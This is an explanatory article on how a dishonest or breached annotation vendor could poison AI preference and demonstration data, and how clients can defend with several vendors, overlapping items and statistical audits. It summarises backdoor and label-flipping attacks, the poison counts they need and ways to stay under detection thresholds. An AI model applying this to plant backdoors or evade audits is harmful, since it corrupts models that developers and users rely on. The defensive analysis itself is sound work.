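# Using several annotation vendors and secret client audits to defend AI training data against a dishonest vendor

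## What a client buys from annotation vendors and how a whole vendor could poison it

Annotation vendors supply the human judgments and human-written text on which AI developers train their models. A developer (the client) might want a hundred thousand opinions on which of two chatbot answers is better, or a few thousand expert answers from doctors and programmers. The vendor recruits, manages and pays the people who produce them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all hire human specialists for this work, directly or through vendors, even though these companies already have the strongest models.

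The client then trains its model on the annotations the vendor returns. This makes the model vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that the model learns behavior the attacker chose. Vendors already have routines for catching a single dishonest annotator, but a vendor-wide attack is harder to catch. In such an attack, the vendor's management directs the poisoning or an intruder gains access to the systems that handle all of the vendor's work, so the client can no longer trust checks among the vendor's annotators.

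Intruders do get into annotation vendors. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had confirmed a security breach through LiteLLM, a third-party software tool. The concern was exposed data, not poisoned data, but someone who can read a vendor's files may well be able to edit them.

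### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Clients buy two main kinds of item. A demonstration is a prompt with a good answer that somebody wrote, and the client trains its model to reproduce the answer (supervised fine-tuning). A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and an annotator's judgment of which is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert gives an example in which two chatbots each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and the reader has to pick one. Preference pairs exist for cases like this, where there is no answer key, and also because, as Lambert points out, people can judge which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one.

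Developers usually train on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards. In the classical method, the preference pairs go into a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a numerical score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe as the most common approach:

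P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If the two scores are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The client then has the chatbot write answers, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

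When the reward model already favors the honest answer, a false label changes d more than another honest label does. A label pulls on d with a force equal to one minus the probability the model already gave that label. If A leads by two points, another honest label for A pulls with a force of 0.12, while a false label for B pulls the other way with a force of 0.88, about seven times as hard.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot itself so that chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. The vendor's choices affect the chatbot's behavior under both methods.

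They do not steer everything, though. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training in which a fixed rule scores the model's answers, for instance by checking a solution, and notes that an attacker there has no outside preference labels to corrupt. Wang and colleagues point out that no rule can verify whether a story is engaging, so developers still need people to judge that. Developers are therefore most exposed to vendors where correctness is a matter of judgment.

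### Who controls what

*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a real purchase of annotations. The client, NVIDIA, took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, generated answers with 17 language models, wrote the guidelines, and required three to five independent annotators per item. Scale AI found and managed the annotators for general, scientific and programming items, and a second vendor, Translated, did so for multilingual items. More than 6,400 people took part. For each item, NVIDIA averaged the three scores that agreed best, but discarded the item if even those three were far apart.

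The client knew what it had asked and which answers it had shown. The vendors decided who worked on each item, how to manage those people, and what to report. A client can require independence in a contract, but it cannot confirm it using the delivered scores alone.

Clients and vendors divide the work differently from project to project. For the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI also wrote about half of the prompts and ran its own quality assurance, with at least two human reviews of each annotation, before NVIDIA checked the data independently. When a client buys demonstrations, the vendor usually writes the answers too. Each of these extra jobs gives a dishonest vendor more opportunity to poison the data.

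The running example is a client that buys 100,000 preference pairs, either all from one vendor or 20,000 from each of five. Suppose that two honest annotators who see the same pair give different labels 30% of the time (the honest disagreement rate). These round figures are illustrative. If every pair is equally contested and an honest annotator picks the more popular answer with probability p, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.30, and p is about 0.82. An entirely honest vendor that supplies one label per pair would thus return around 18,000 labels that most annotators would have given the other way, and a dishonest vendor could hide poisoned labels among labels like these.

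### Why checks inside the vendor fail

Ordinary quality control deals with haste and carelessness. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) warn in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* that paying per item may encourage annotators to work faster, whereas a flat rate with quality metrics may encourage better work. Voting is a good remedy for such errors. In the running example, a single honest annotator gives the less popular answer on 18% of pairs. A majority vote among three independent annotators reduces this to about 9%.

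That improvement depends entirely on the annotators being independent. A dishonest vendor can tell all three annotators what to choose, overwrite their votes before delivery, or invent the annotators. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) lists "sybil" workers, large numbers of fake workers competing for tasks, as a common category of fraud on crowdsourcing platforms, and a vendor that keeps its own staff list could do this more easily than any outsider. The client would see three matching votes and might take them for a sign of quality. Filters like NVIDIA's could make things worse. If three of five annotators agree to give identical scores, a rule that keeps the three closest scores keeps theirs and drops the two honest ones.

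*Social Turing Tests* (2012) already called majority voting the most common way to handle unreliable crowdsourcing workers and noted that it is vulnerable to collusion. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. A weighted vote did worse than a plain majority once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool, while two statistical methods stayed accurate until the share reached around 35%. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added colluding workers, who all gave the same label, until malicious workers supplied half of all labels. Neither experiment tested a malicious share above half, although a dishonest vendor can control every label it delivers.

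*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a statistical method for spotting saboteurs from the labels alone. The method needs more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible labels, so a choice between two answers requires at least five. It also assumes that the adversaries do not take the honest answers into account. An attacker who controls the whole vendor breaks both conditions, since it may leave no honest annotator in place and can read every honest answer before deciding what to send. Extra reviewers at the same vendor do not help, for the same reason.

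### Four ways to poison a delivery

Wu and colleagues limit how many labels their attacker can flip, because fake accounts and bribes cost money. A vendor that edits its own delivery file hardly faces that limit. The risk of being caught restrains it instead, so it is useful to sort attacks by the trace they leave. Poison density, the share of one vendor's delivered items that are poisoned, matters throughout.

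A *broad tilt* shifts labels slightly in one direction across most kinds of item. Suppose one of the five vendors in the running example wants wordier chatbots, and honest annotators would favor the longer answer in 10,000 of its 20,000 pairs. The vendor flips 1,000 of the other 10,000 labels, spread across every topic. The longer answer is now labeled better in 55% of the pairs, at a poison density of 5%. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes a similar attack, RankPoison, in which flipped preference labels made models write noticeably longer answers without much damage to their other behavior.

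*Topical flipping* reverses labels only on items about a chosen subject. If 400 of a vendor's 20,000 pairs concern making tea, the vendor can reverse those 400 and leave the rest alone. The model learns to give poor advice about tea, and the vendor's overall figures barely change. Wu and colleagues tested a related attack, which promotes or demotes a chosen answer. One simple method promotes a target by flipping the pairs whose losing answer most resembles it. In some settings, flipping a tiny share of the labels was enough. They also explain that reading the labels does not reliably expose the attack, because preferences have no gold standard and a false label may look like an unusual but sincere opinion.

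*Trigger poisoning* corrupts only items that contain a trigger, a word or feature that switches on the planted behavior. The result is a backdoor: the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, used the everyday sentence "What do you think?" as their trigger, placed it at the end of users' questions, and rewrote the preferred answers to mention a chosen name, such as Starbucks. They trained 22 models this way and compared each with a clean version. Averaged over four target names, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models differed from their clean versions by less than two points, so a client that tested its chatbot on ordinary questions would probably have noticed nothing. (This version of the attack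 needs control over the text. A vendor that only picks A or B must work with words already in the client's prompts.)

The spread between models is one reason for some caution about how serious the threat is, and a result in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) is another. Two models trained on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts. One possible explanation is that DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write such answers.

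In *correct-label poison*, no single item is wrong. The research literature has a related term, clean-label attacks, which *SAGE* (2026) notes can survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. In a harmless example, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small models on requests to name a bird, with answers from an 1838 book by the naturalist John James Audubon. In 600 of the examples, the user was "Michael" and the answer was a real name that has since gone out of use. Trained on those alone, the models adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with other users and bird names still current, one model's rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

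That result means a client who tests each delivery separately could train a trial model on a single vendor's data, find next to nothing, and still end up with a backdoor after mixing in clean data from elsewhere. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that demonstrations that merely look concise can also hide an attack. The researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to everyday prompts, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favor the United Kingdom, and none of the 11 data-level defenses they tried reliably stopped the attack.

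A vendor usually has to write or select the text to plant correct-label poison, so this is mainly a problem for demonstrations. However, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes a version for preference pairs in image generation, which assumes the attacker can access the annotation workflow.

### Three defenses outside the vendor

A client that cannot trust a vendor's internal checks needs other evidence. It can hire several independent vendors and either split the items, so that each goes to only one vendor, or overlap them, so that two or more vendors label the same item without knowing it is shared. It can label a secret audit sample itself and compare its labels with the vendor's. It can also compare label distributions across vendors, such as how often each favors the longer answer, and investigate a vendor that stands out.

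Nobody appears to have published a field test of any of these defenses against a malicious annotation vendor. Support for them comes from learning theory, poisoning experiments like those above, and experience with surveys and clinical trials, where organizers have had to deal with data collectors who fabricated data.

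## Dividing items among vendors

In the running example, if the client gives all 100,000 preference pairs to one vendor, that vendor controls every label. If it instead gives 20,000 pairs to each of five vendors, a single dishonest vendor controls a fifth of the labels. How much this helps depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs, and researchers have measured very different amounts for different attacks.

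### How the split works

The client prepares the pairs, shuffles them, and assigns each one to a vendor at random. With N vendors, no vendor gets more than 1/N of the total. When the labels come back, the client records which vendor supplied each one (the vendor tag) and keeps the tags through training.

Items have to be assigned at random because the cap limits only a vendor's share of the whole order, and an attacker may care about just one subject. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 pairs are about making tea. A vendor given a random fifth of the order would get about 400 of them, and almost always between 350 and 450, so even if it reversed every tea label it handled, around four-fifths of the tea labels would still be honest. NVIDIA divided its purchase by specialty, with one vendor handling every multilingual item. Dividing work this way helps a client find people with the right skills, but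 it effectively left NVIDIA with a single vendor for those items. A client could avoid this by hiring at least two vendors for each specialty and dividing the items between them at random.

Vendors also shouldn't be able to choose their items. A vendor that can decline work, or select it from a shared queue, could collect most of the tea pairs. Randomization protects demonstrations much less when the vendor also writes the prompts, because the vendor then decides what its items are about.

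Tagging each item with its vendor costs almost nothing. The tags let the client compare vendors, retrain without one vendor's data, and find everything a vendor supplied if that vendor reports a break-in a year later.

### How much one vendor would have to poison

If an attack needs to poison a share f of the whole dataset, a vendor with 1/N of the data must poison a share N × f of its own output.

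Rando and Tramèr measured such a share for preference data in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They took 42,537 pairs in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers, added the word "SUDO" to some of the prompts, and reversed the labels on those pairs. The goal was a chatbot that would comply with any harmful request containing SUDO. For the smaller of two reward models, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to cut accuracy at identifying the safer answer from 73% to about 43% when the trigger was present.

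The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning, the general backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% of the pairs, although 3% was enough for a backdoor confined to one subject, murder. If five vendors supplied equal shares of the pairs, one acting alone would have to poison a quarter of its output to reach 5%. With more than 20 equal vendors, no single vendor could reach 5% even by poisoning its entire output.

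Other measurements mostly fall in the same range or below it. *GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on preference data needed 1–5% of the data, which is 5–25% of one vendor's output if five vendors split the work equally. The partly successful attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used 10% of the pairs, or half of such a vendor's output.

An attacker who chooses pairs carefully may need to poison far fewer. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the SUDO-style attack on models trained with DPO. They trained a model on clean data, used it to score how strongly each pair would influence training, and poisoned the highest-scoring pairs. For one model, poisoning the top 0.5% did about as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's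 answers at 3.4 out of 5 in both cases.

Splitting the data makes this selection harder. A vendor given a random fifth of 100,000 pairs would receive only about 100 of the 500 most influential ones, so to poison 500 pairs it would have to include about 400 less influential ones. It would also need to know which model the client planned to train, because Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the two other models they tested.

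Another attack used no trigger and was meant to make the model more harmful everywhere. For this attack, poisoning the most influential 25% of pairs worked about as well as poisoning a random 50%. One of five vendors with equal shares can't poison 25% of the data, even if every label it delivers is false.

These figures are not strict thresholds. In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the pairs to make models mention a chosen name, and 5% to make them less helpful or truthful. They then varied the share between 0.01% and 5% and found that the effect grew roughly exponentially with it. For the name "Tesla" and the model Llama-3-8b, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the rate of mentions by about four. If a vendor poisons 5% of its output, that poison makes up 5% of the total data when the vendor has the whole order, but only 1% when it has a fifth. By the paper's fitted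 curve, the name would appear in most triggered answers at 5% and in about 0.25% of them at 1%.

That comparison covers only one trigger, though. When Fu and colleagues replaced their everyday trigger sentence with "SUDO" and still poisoned 3% of the pairs, the same model's increase in mentions rose from about 6 percentage points to 97. A client therefore can't determine a safe number of vendors from any single experiment.

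### When the number of poisoned items matters more than the share

The cap offers much less protection if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned items. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. They planted documents meant to teach models to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

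Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly upload its user's credentials. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, but models commonly learned it from about 1,000 or more.

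A count of 250 isn't a universal constant, however. *SilentCall* needed several times as many examples, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attack that needed far more still. In that experiment, poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus produced a backdoor that worked on about a fifth of prompts at least once in 32 attempts. At 0.0005%, which is roughly as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, it almost never worked. (This was a single run at each level.)

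Theory suggests one reason why the share matters in some attacks and the count in others. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many false pairs an attacker must add to impose a complete set of behaviors on a model, and found that the answer depends on how much data the client already has. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe this dependence as linear, and derive a bound of their own for reversed labels in a simplified version of DPO:

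number of reversed labels ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

Here g is the total push that the clean data exert on the model once it behaves as the attacker wants, and β is a DPO setting. Reversing a label changes the total push by at most 2β, so the attacker needs enough reversals to cancel g. Clean pairs that conflict with the attacker's goal tend to add to g, so doubling their number roughly doubles the number of reversals needed. Clean pairs unrelated to the goal add little. If the attacker invents a trigger that appears nowhere else in the data, hardly any clean pairs add much to g, and a fixed number of poisoned pairs may be enough.

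Random assignment helps more than the count alone suggests when the trigger has to come from the client's own prompts, because about four-fifths of the pairs containing it go to the other vendors, who label them honestly. A vendor that writes its own prompts can avoid these opposing labels by inventing a trigger.

It doesn't fully explain Rando and Tramèr's result, since SUDO was also an invented trigger and they still needed 5% poison. Reinforcement learning seems to have been the extra obstacle, because the reward model had already broken at 0.5%. They also never varied the size of the clean dataset, so the attack could in principle depend on the number of poisoned pairs, about 2,100, rather than their share. Their main evidence that the share matters is that two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the model saw more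 poisoned prompts in total over the two passes.

The table shows what both readings would require of a vendor with 20,000 of the client's 100,000 items.

| Attack | Amount used | Vendor's poison density if the share matters | Vendor's poison density if the count matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | 0.5% (212 pairs) | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Rando and Tramèr, chatbot | 5% (about 2,130 pairs) | 25% | 11% |
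| Pathmanathan and colleagues, influential pairs with a trigger | 0.5% (212 pairs) | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, influential pairs without a trigger | 25% (about 10,600 pairs) | impossible | 53% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, agent backdoor | about 1,000 demonstrations | – | 5% |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | 250 pretraining documents | – | 1.3% |

(Pretraining documents are not annotation items, so the last row only gives a sense of scale.) Even an honest vendor disagrees with the majority on 18% of labels, so a poison density of 1–5% could easily go unnoticed. The cap alone therefore doesn't stop most of the backdoors in the table.

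The client also can't assume that a small amount of poisoned data has had no effect because the model looks normal partway through training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that came from less than 1% of the fine-tuning data and stayed almost completely dormant until harmless reinforcement learning strengthened them.

### More vendors mean more chances of a compromise

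Splitting items among vendors has two opposing effects. The helpful one is that it raises the density of poison in a dishonest vendor's data. An attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned pairs and controls the only vendor can hide them among 100,000 pairs, a density of 1%. If the attacker controls one of five vendors, it has to hide them among 20,000, which raises the density to 5%. With N vendors receiving equal shares, the same amount of poison is N times as dense.

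The harmful effect is that every additional vendor is another company that might be dishonest or let an intruder in. If each vendor has an independent probability c of being compromised, then

P(at least one compromised vendor) = 1 − (1 − c)^N

With c = 2%, the probability rises from 2% for one vendor to 9.6% for five. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has published a rate for annotation vendors.

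| Vendors | Density of 1,000 poisoned pairs in one delivery | At least one vendor compromised | At least two vendors compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.0% | – |
| 2 | 2% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 3% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 5% | 9.6% | 0.38% |
| 10 | 10% | 18.3% | 1.6% |

The expected share of the data held by compromised vendors is 2% in every row. Dividing the items among vendors replaces a small chance that all of the data is compromised with a larger chance that part of it is.

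Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the data an attack needs. If it needs more than a fifth, as Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack without a trigger did, five vendors are safer than one. The attacker would have to control at least two of them, which has a probability of 0.38%, compared with 2% for a single vendor. If an attack needs only a few hundred items, any compromised vendor can carry it out, and using five vendors raises the client's risk from 2% to 9.6%.

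When one vendor can carry out an attack alone, splitting the items helps only if the client catches a larger share of such attacks. A compromise somewhere is now 4.8 times as likely, so a compromised vendor's chance of escaping detection has to fall by at least that factor. The higher density helps but doesn't guarantee this. If the client inspects items one by one and spreads the same number of inspections over five vendors, it inspects a fifth as many items from each, which roughly cancels the fivefold rise in density.

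All of these probabilities assume that vendors fail independently, which may be wrong if they share software, subcontractors or owners.

### Using the tags to find the odd vendor out

The tags allow the client to do something that it could never do with a single vendor, which is to look for a delivery that doesn't fit with the others. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved what this can achieve. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for asking whether a learner gets close to the lowest achievable error once it has enough data.)

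In the paper's setting, N sources each have m labeled items. At least k of the sources are honest, and their items are independent draws from the same distribution. An adversary controls the rest. It can see all the data, knows which learning method the client will use, and can replace its sources' items and labels with anything. The share of dishonest sources is α = (N − k)/N.

The client needs a measure of how different two deliveries are. Konstantinov and colleagues use the *discrepancy distance*:

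d(i, j) = the largest value, over all models h, of |error of h on delivery i − error of h on delivery j|

The error of h on a delivery is its average loss, which for preference pairs can be the share of labels it gets wrong. In the wordiness attack described earlier, the crude model "the longer answer is always better" is wrong on 50% of an honest vendor's labels but only 45% of the dishonest vendor's, so the distance between their deliveries is at least five percentage points. A different model might reveal a larger gap. To search for one, the client could train a model to agree with one vendor's labels and disagree with the other's. The better it does both, the more the two vendors differ.

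To filter the vendors, the client computes the distance between every pair and trusts a vendor if its distance to at least half of the others is below a threshold. It sets the threshold high enough that the distance between two honest vendors will almost certainly fall below it, despite chance differences in the items they received. It then trains on the combined data of the vendors it trusts.

The proof assumes that most vendors are honest. Honest vendors' data sets are close to one another, so each honest vendor is close to enough others to pass. A dishonest vendor can pass only if its data is close to that of at least half of the other vendors. At least one of those vendors must be honest, because the other dishonest vendors are too few to make up half. Any model's error on the dishonest vendor's data is therefore close to its error on honest data, which limits the harm the vendor can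 do on average.

Konstantinov and colleagues show that, for many common types of model, the resulting model's error exceeds the best achievable error by at most about

1/√(km) + α/√m

where they leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is what the client would get from the honest vendors' data alone, and the second is the price of having an adversary. In the running example with one dishonest vendor in five, m = 20,000, k = 4 and α = 0.2. The terms come to 0.0035 and 0.0014, for a total of 0.0049. A client that somehow knew one honest vendor and used only its 20,000 labels would get 0.0071. Five vendors with a dishonest one among them can therefore be better than a single vendor that is certainly honest.

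This assumes that the adversary's vendors are fixed in advance. An intruder might instead see every delivery before choosing which vendors to corrupt. The filter still works in that case, but the α in the second term is replaced by its fourth root, which raises it from 0.2 to 0.67. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this increase comes from their method of proof.

### Two vendors, three vendors and more

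With two vendors, an honest majority means that both are honest, so the theorem gives no guarantee if one is dishonest. If the deliveries are far apart, the filter rejects both, and the client learns that something is wrong but not which vendor is responsible. If the deliveries are close, the filter accepts both.

Three vendors are the smallest number that can identify a culprit. Suppose that A and B are honest and C is not. If C's labels differ noticeably, A and B are close to each other, C is far from both, and the client drops C. It loses a third of its data. If C poisons lightly enough to stay within the threshold, the client keeps all three and accepts some poison. If B and C are both dishonest and poison their data in the same way, the filter trusts those two and throws out A, the only honest vendor. (If they poison in different ways, all three are far apart and the filter trusts nobody,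 which at least serves as an alarm.)

A fourth vendor doesn't increase the number of dishonest vendors the client can tolerate, since two out of four is not a minority. With five vendors, the client can tolerate two dishonest ones. With c = 2%, the chance that dishonest vendors form a majority is about 0.12% for three vendors and 0.008% for five. A client with labels it trusts, such as its own, doesn't need most vendors to be honest.

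### What the client loses by merging the data first

Clients lose the protection of using several vendors if they combine all the deliveries into one training dataset, as many would. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that this happens even if the client then uses a method designed to resist bad data. Against any such method, an adversary can in some cases cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, where α is the fraction of vendors that are dishonest. With one dishonest vendor in five, that threshold is 3.1%, and buying more data doesn't lower it.

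The proof uses two kinds of item, a common one and a rare one. In the running example, 12.5% of items would be rare. The four honest vendors deliver 80,000 items, about 10,000 of which are rare, and label all the rare ones A. The dishonest vendor delivers 10,000 rare items labeled B and fills the rest of its delivery with correctly labeled common items. Once the client merges the deliveries, it has about 10,000 votes for A and 10,000 for B, and no algorithm can do better than guess which label is correct. If the client keeps tags showing which vendor labeled each item, it can see that four vendors chose A and one chose B.

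This adversary chooses its own items. A vendor that writes demonstrations may be able to do that, but a vendor that labels pairs assigned at random by the client can't. It would receive about 2,500 of the rare items, and the honest labels would outnumber its false ones by four to one. Merging is therefore more dangerous for demonstrations than for preference pairs, although the client has no good reason to discard the tags in either case.

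Tags don't remove the problem completely. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds for every possible method, including ones that use the tags. An adversary can sometimes cause an error above α/(8m), again with a probability of more than 1 in 20. The formula doesn't include the number of vendors, so if a fixed share of vendors is dishonest, hiring more of them won't push the error toward zero unless each one also delivers more items. If a client has a fixed budget of 100,000 pairs, adding vendors means each one delivers fewer pairs, which raises the bound.

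The proof again relies on a rare item, this time one so rare that it probably appears in no more than one honest vendor's delivery. The dishonest vendor copies that delivery and reverses the label on the rare item. The client then has two deliveries with opposite labels for the item and three that don't include it. In the running example, the bound is only about one error in a million, far below what the filter guarantees, so better methods may be possible.

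### What the theorem means for a real client

The theorem assumes that honest vendors draw from one distribution. Random assignment gives vendors similar items, but one vendor's annotators may still be younger, live in another country or read the guidelines more strictly. If honest vendors differ by three percentage points, the client has to widen its threshold by about three points or risk expelling an honest vendor. The wider threshold lets a dishonest vendor deviate further without being expelled. Dividing items by specialty is worse. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a proof by Qiao that, when honest sources cover different kinds of input, no method can robustly learn one model for all of them, although learning a separate model for each is possible.

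The theorem is also hard to apply to large models. It covers methods that search over every possible model, and Konstantinov and colleagues did not consider how much computation that would take. The full bound also includes a term that grows with the model's complexity. For a large neural network, that term would probably be so big that the guarantee would be meaningless. The client can still use the filter as a practical test, but it shouldn't assume that the error rate above holds for a language model.

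The most serious limitation is that the theorem bounds average error. If a vendor with 20,000 labels reverses all 100 labels on pairs that contain some trigger word, it changes 0.5% of its labels, which can shift any model's error on its delivery by at most half a percentage point. Chance alone often produces a gap that large between two honest vendors of that size. With five vendors, the theorem's threshold for being 95% sure of keeping every honest one is about 4.9 points, even without the term for complexity. The trigger attack would almost certainly pass, and so would reversing 400 tea labels, which can add at most two points. The wordiness attack, at five points, is borderline.

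The guarantee for the finished model is similarly loose. With the constants restored but the complexity term still left out, it allows the model's error to exceed the best achievable error by about five percentage points. A model could meet this guarantee and still get every question about tea wrong, if fewer than 5% of questions were about tea.

A client could lower the threshold by testing a short list of suspicions, such as a preference for longer answers, instead of every possible model, but it would then have to guess what the attacker wanted. The client also couldn't check the 100 trigger pairs directly, because in a pure split nobody else has labeled them.

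## Giving the same items to several vendors

The client can get the missing second opinion by giving vendors overlapping items. It picks a random fraction q of its items and sends each to k vendors instead of one, without telling the vendors which items they share.

In the running example, let q be 10% and k be two. The client draws 10,000 of its 100,000 preference pairs and gives each one to two vendors chosen at random. Every vendor then labels about 22,000 pairs, of which 4,000 also go to another vendor, and the client pays for 110,000 labels instead of 100,000.

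Suppose a trigger word appears in 500 of the 100,000 pairs. About 50 of those go to two vendors, and a dishonest vendor sees about 20 of the 50. Two honest vendors would give conflicting labels on about 6 of those 20. If the dishonest vendor reverses every label on pairs with the trigger, its labels will conflict with the other vendors' on about 14. The client can notice this only if it checks that word.

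The vendors must not be able to recognize the shared items, because a dishonest vendor would label those honestly and poison the rest. Shared items therefore need the same format and delivery schedule as the others, and the scheme fails if vendors compare the items they received.

### Two labels or three

As with the filter, the client needs three vendors, A, B and C, to identify a culprit, but it only needs to send each shared item to two of them. If C reverses all its labels, A and B still disagree on 30% of the items they share, while C disagrees with each of them on 70%.

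The client needs three labels on an item to correct it by vote. If any two honest vendors disagree on 30% of items, three honest vendors all agree on 55%, and each is the odd one out on 15%. If vendor C reverses a fraction f of its labels, its odd-one-out rate rises to 15% + 0.4f, while the rates for A and B stay at 15%.

The vote limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If one of three vendors reverses all its labels, the vote picks the less popular answer for 28% of pairs instead of 9%, because that vendor decides every pair on which the two honest vendors disagree. Without a vote, 82% of the reversed labels would favor the less popular answer.

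### How many shared items it takes to see an attack

Let d be the honest disagreement rate, and suppose one vendor reverses a fraction f of its labels. A shared item can end in conflict in two ways. Either the honest labels would have conflicted anyway and the vendor left its label alone, or they would have agreed and the vendor reversed its own. The expected disagreement is

d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f = d + f(1 − 2d)

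Because of the factor 1 − 2d, reversed labels are harder to detect when honest disagreement is high. With d = 30%, reversing 1% of labels raises disagreement by only 0.4 percentage points, from 30% to 30.4%. With d = 50%, reversing labels would have no effect on disagreement.

To detect the rise, the client compares two rates: how often the suspected vendor conflicts with honest vendors, and how often honest vendors conflict with each other. The standard approximation for the number of shared items needed on each side of the comparison is

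n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the honest rate and p₁ is the rate under attack. The two constants give the client a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real attack. For p₀ = 0.300 and p₁ = 0.304, n is about 163,000, more than the client's entire order. If the vendor instead reverses every label on a topic the client already suspects, disagreement on that topic jumps from 30% to 70%, and n falls to 17. (With so few items the approximation is a little optimistic, and an exact test would need a few more.)

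| Share of labels reversed | d = 20% | d = 30% | d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56,000 | 163,000 | 740,000 |
| 5% | 2,300 | 6,600 | 30,000 |
| 25% | 110 | 280 | 1,200 |
| 100% (within one known topic) | 6 | 17 | 75 |

These figures assume that each label is either A or B, with no ties, that honest vendors all disagree with each other at the same rate, and that the attacker doesn't know which items are shared. They also assume that the attacker reverses labels regardless of how contested each pair is.

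With the 10% overlap described above, the client has 4,000 shared items involving any given vendor and 6,000 involving only the other four. At the same error rates, that is enough to catch a vendor that reverses about 6% of its labels at random. Many of the attacks in the previous section needed only 1–5% of one vendor's output, so the client would often miss them by checking only the overall disagreement rate.

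Checking topic by topic works much better, even if the client doesn't know which topic to suspect. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) sorted its prompts into about 1,000 topics before sending them to the vendor. A client that tested 1,000 topics would need a stricter threshold to avoid dozens of false alarms, but this only raises the number of items needed in the attacked topic from 17 to about 60. If 2% of the order is about making tea, the suspected vendor has about 80 shared tea pairs and the others have 120 among themselves, which is more than enough to detect the attack. But if all 1,000 topics were equally common, the vendor would have about four shared pairs in each, and the client would usually miss the attack. The client can improve its chances by sharing a larger fraction of items on the topics it is worried about.

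### How often honest annotators disagree

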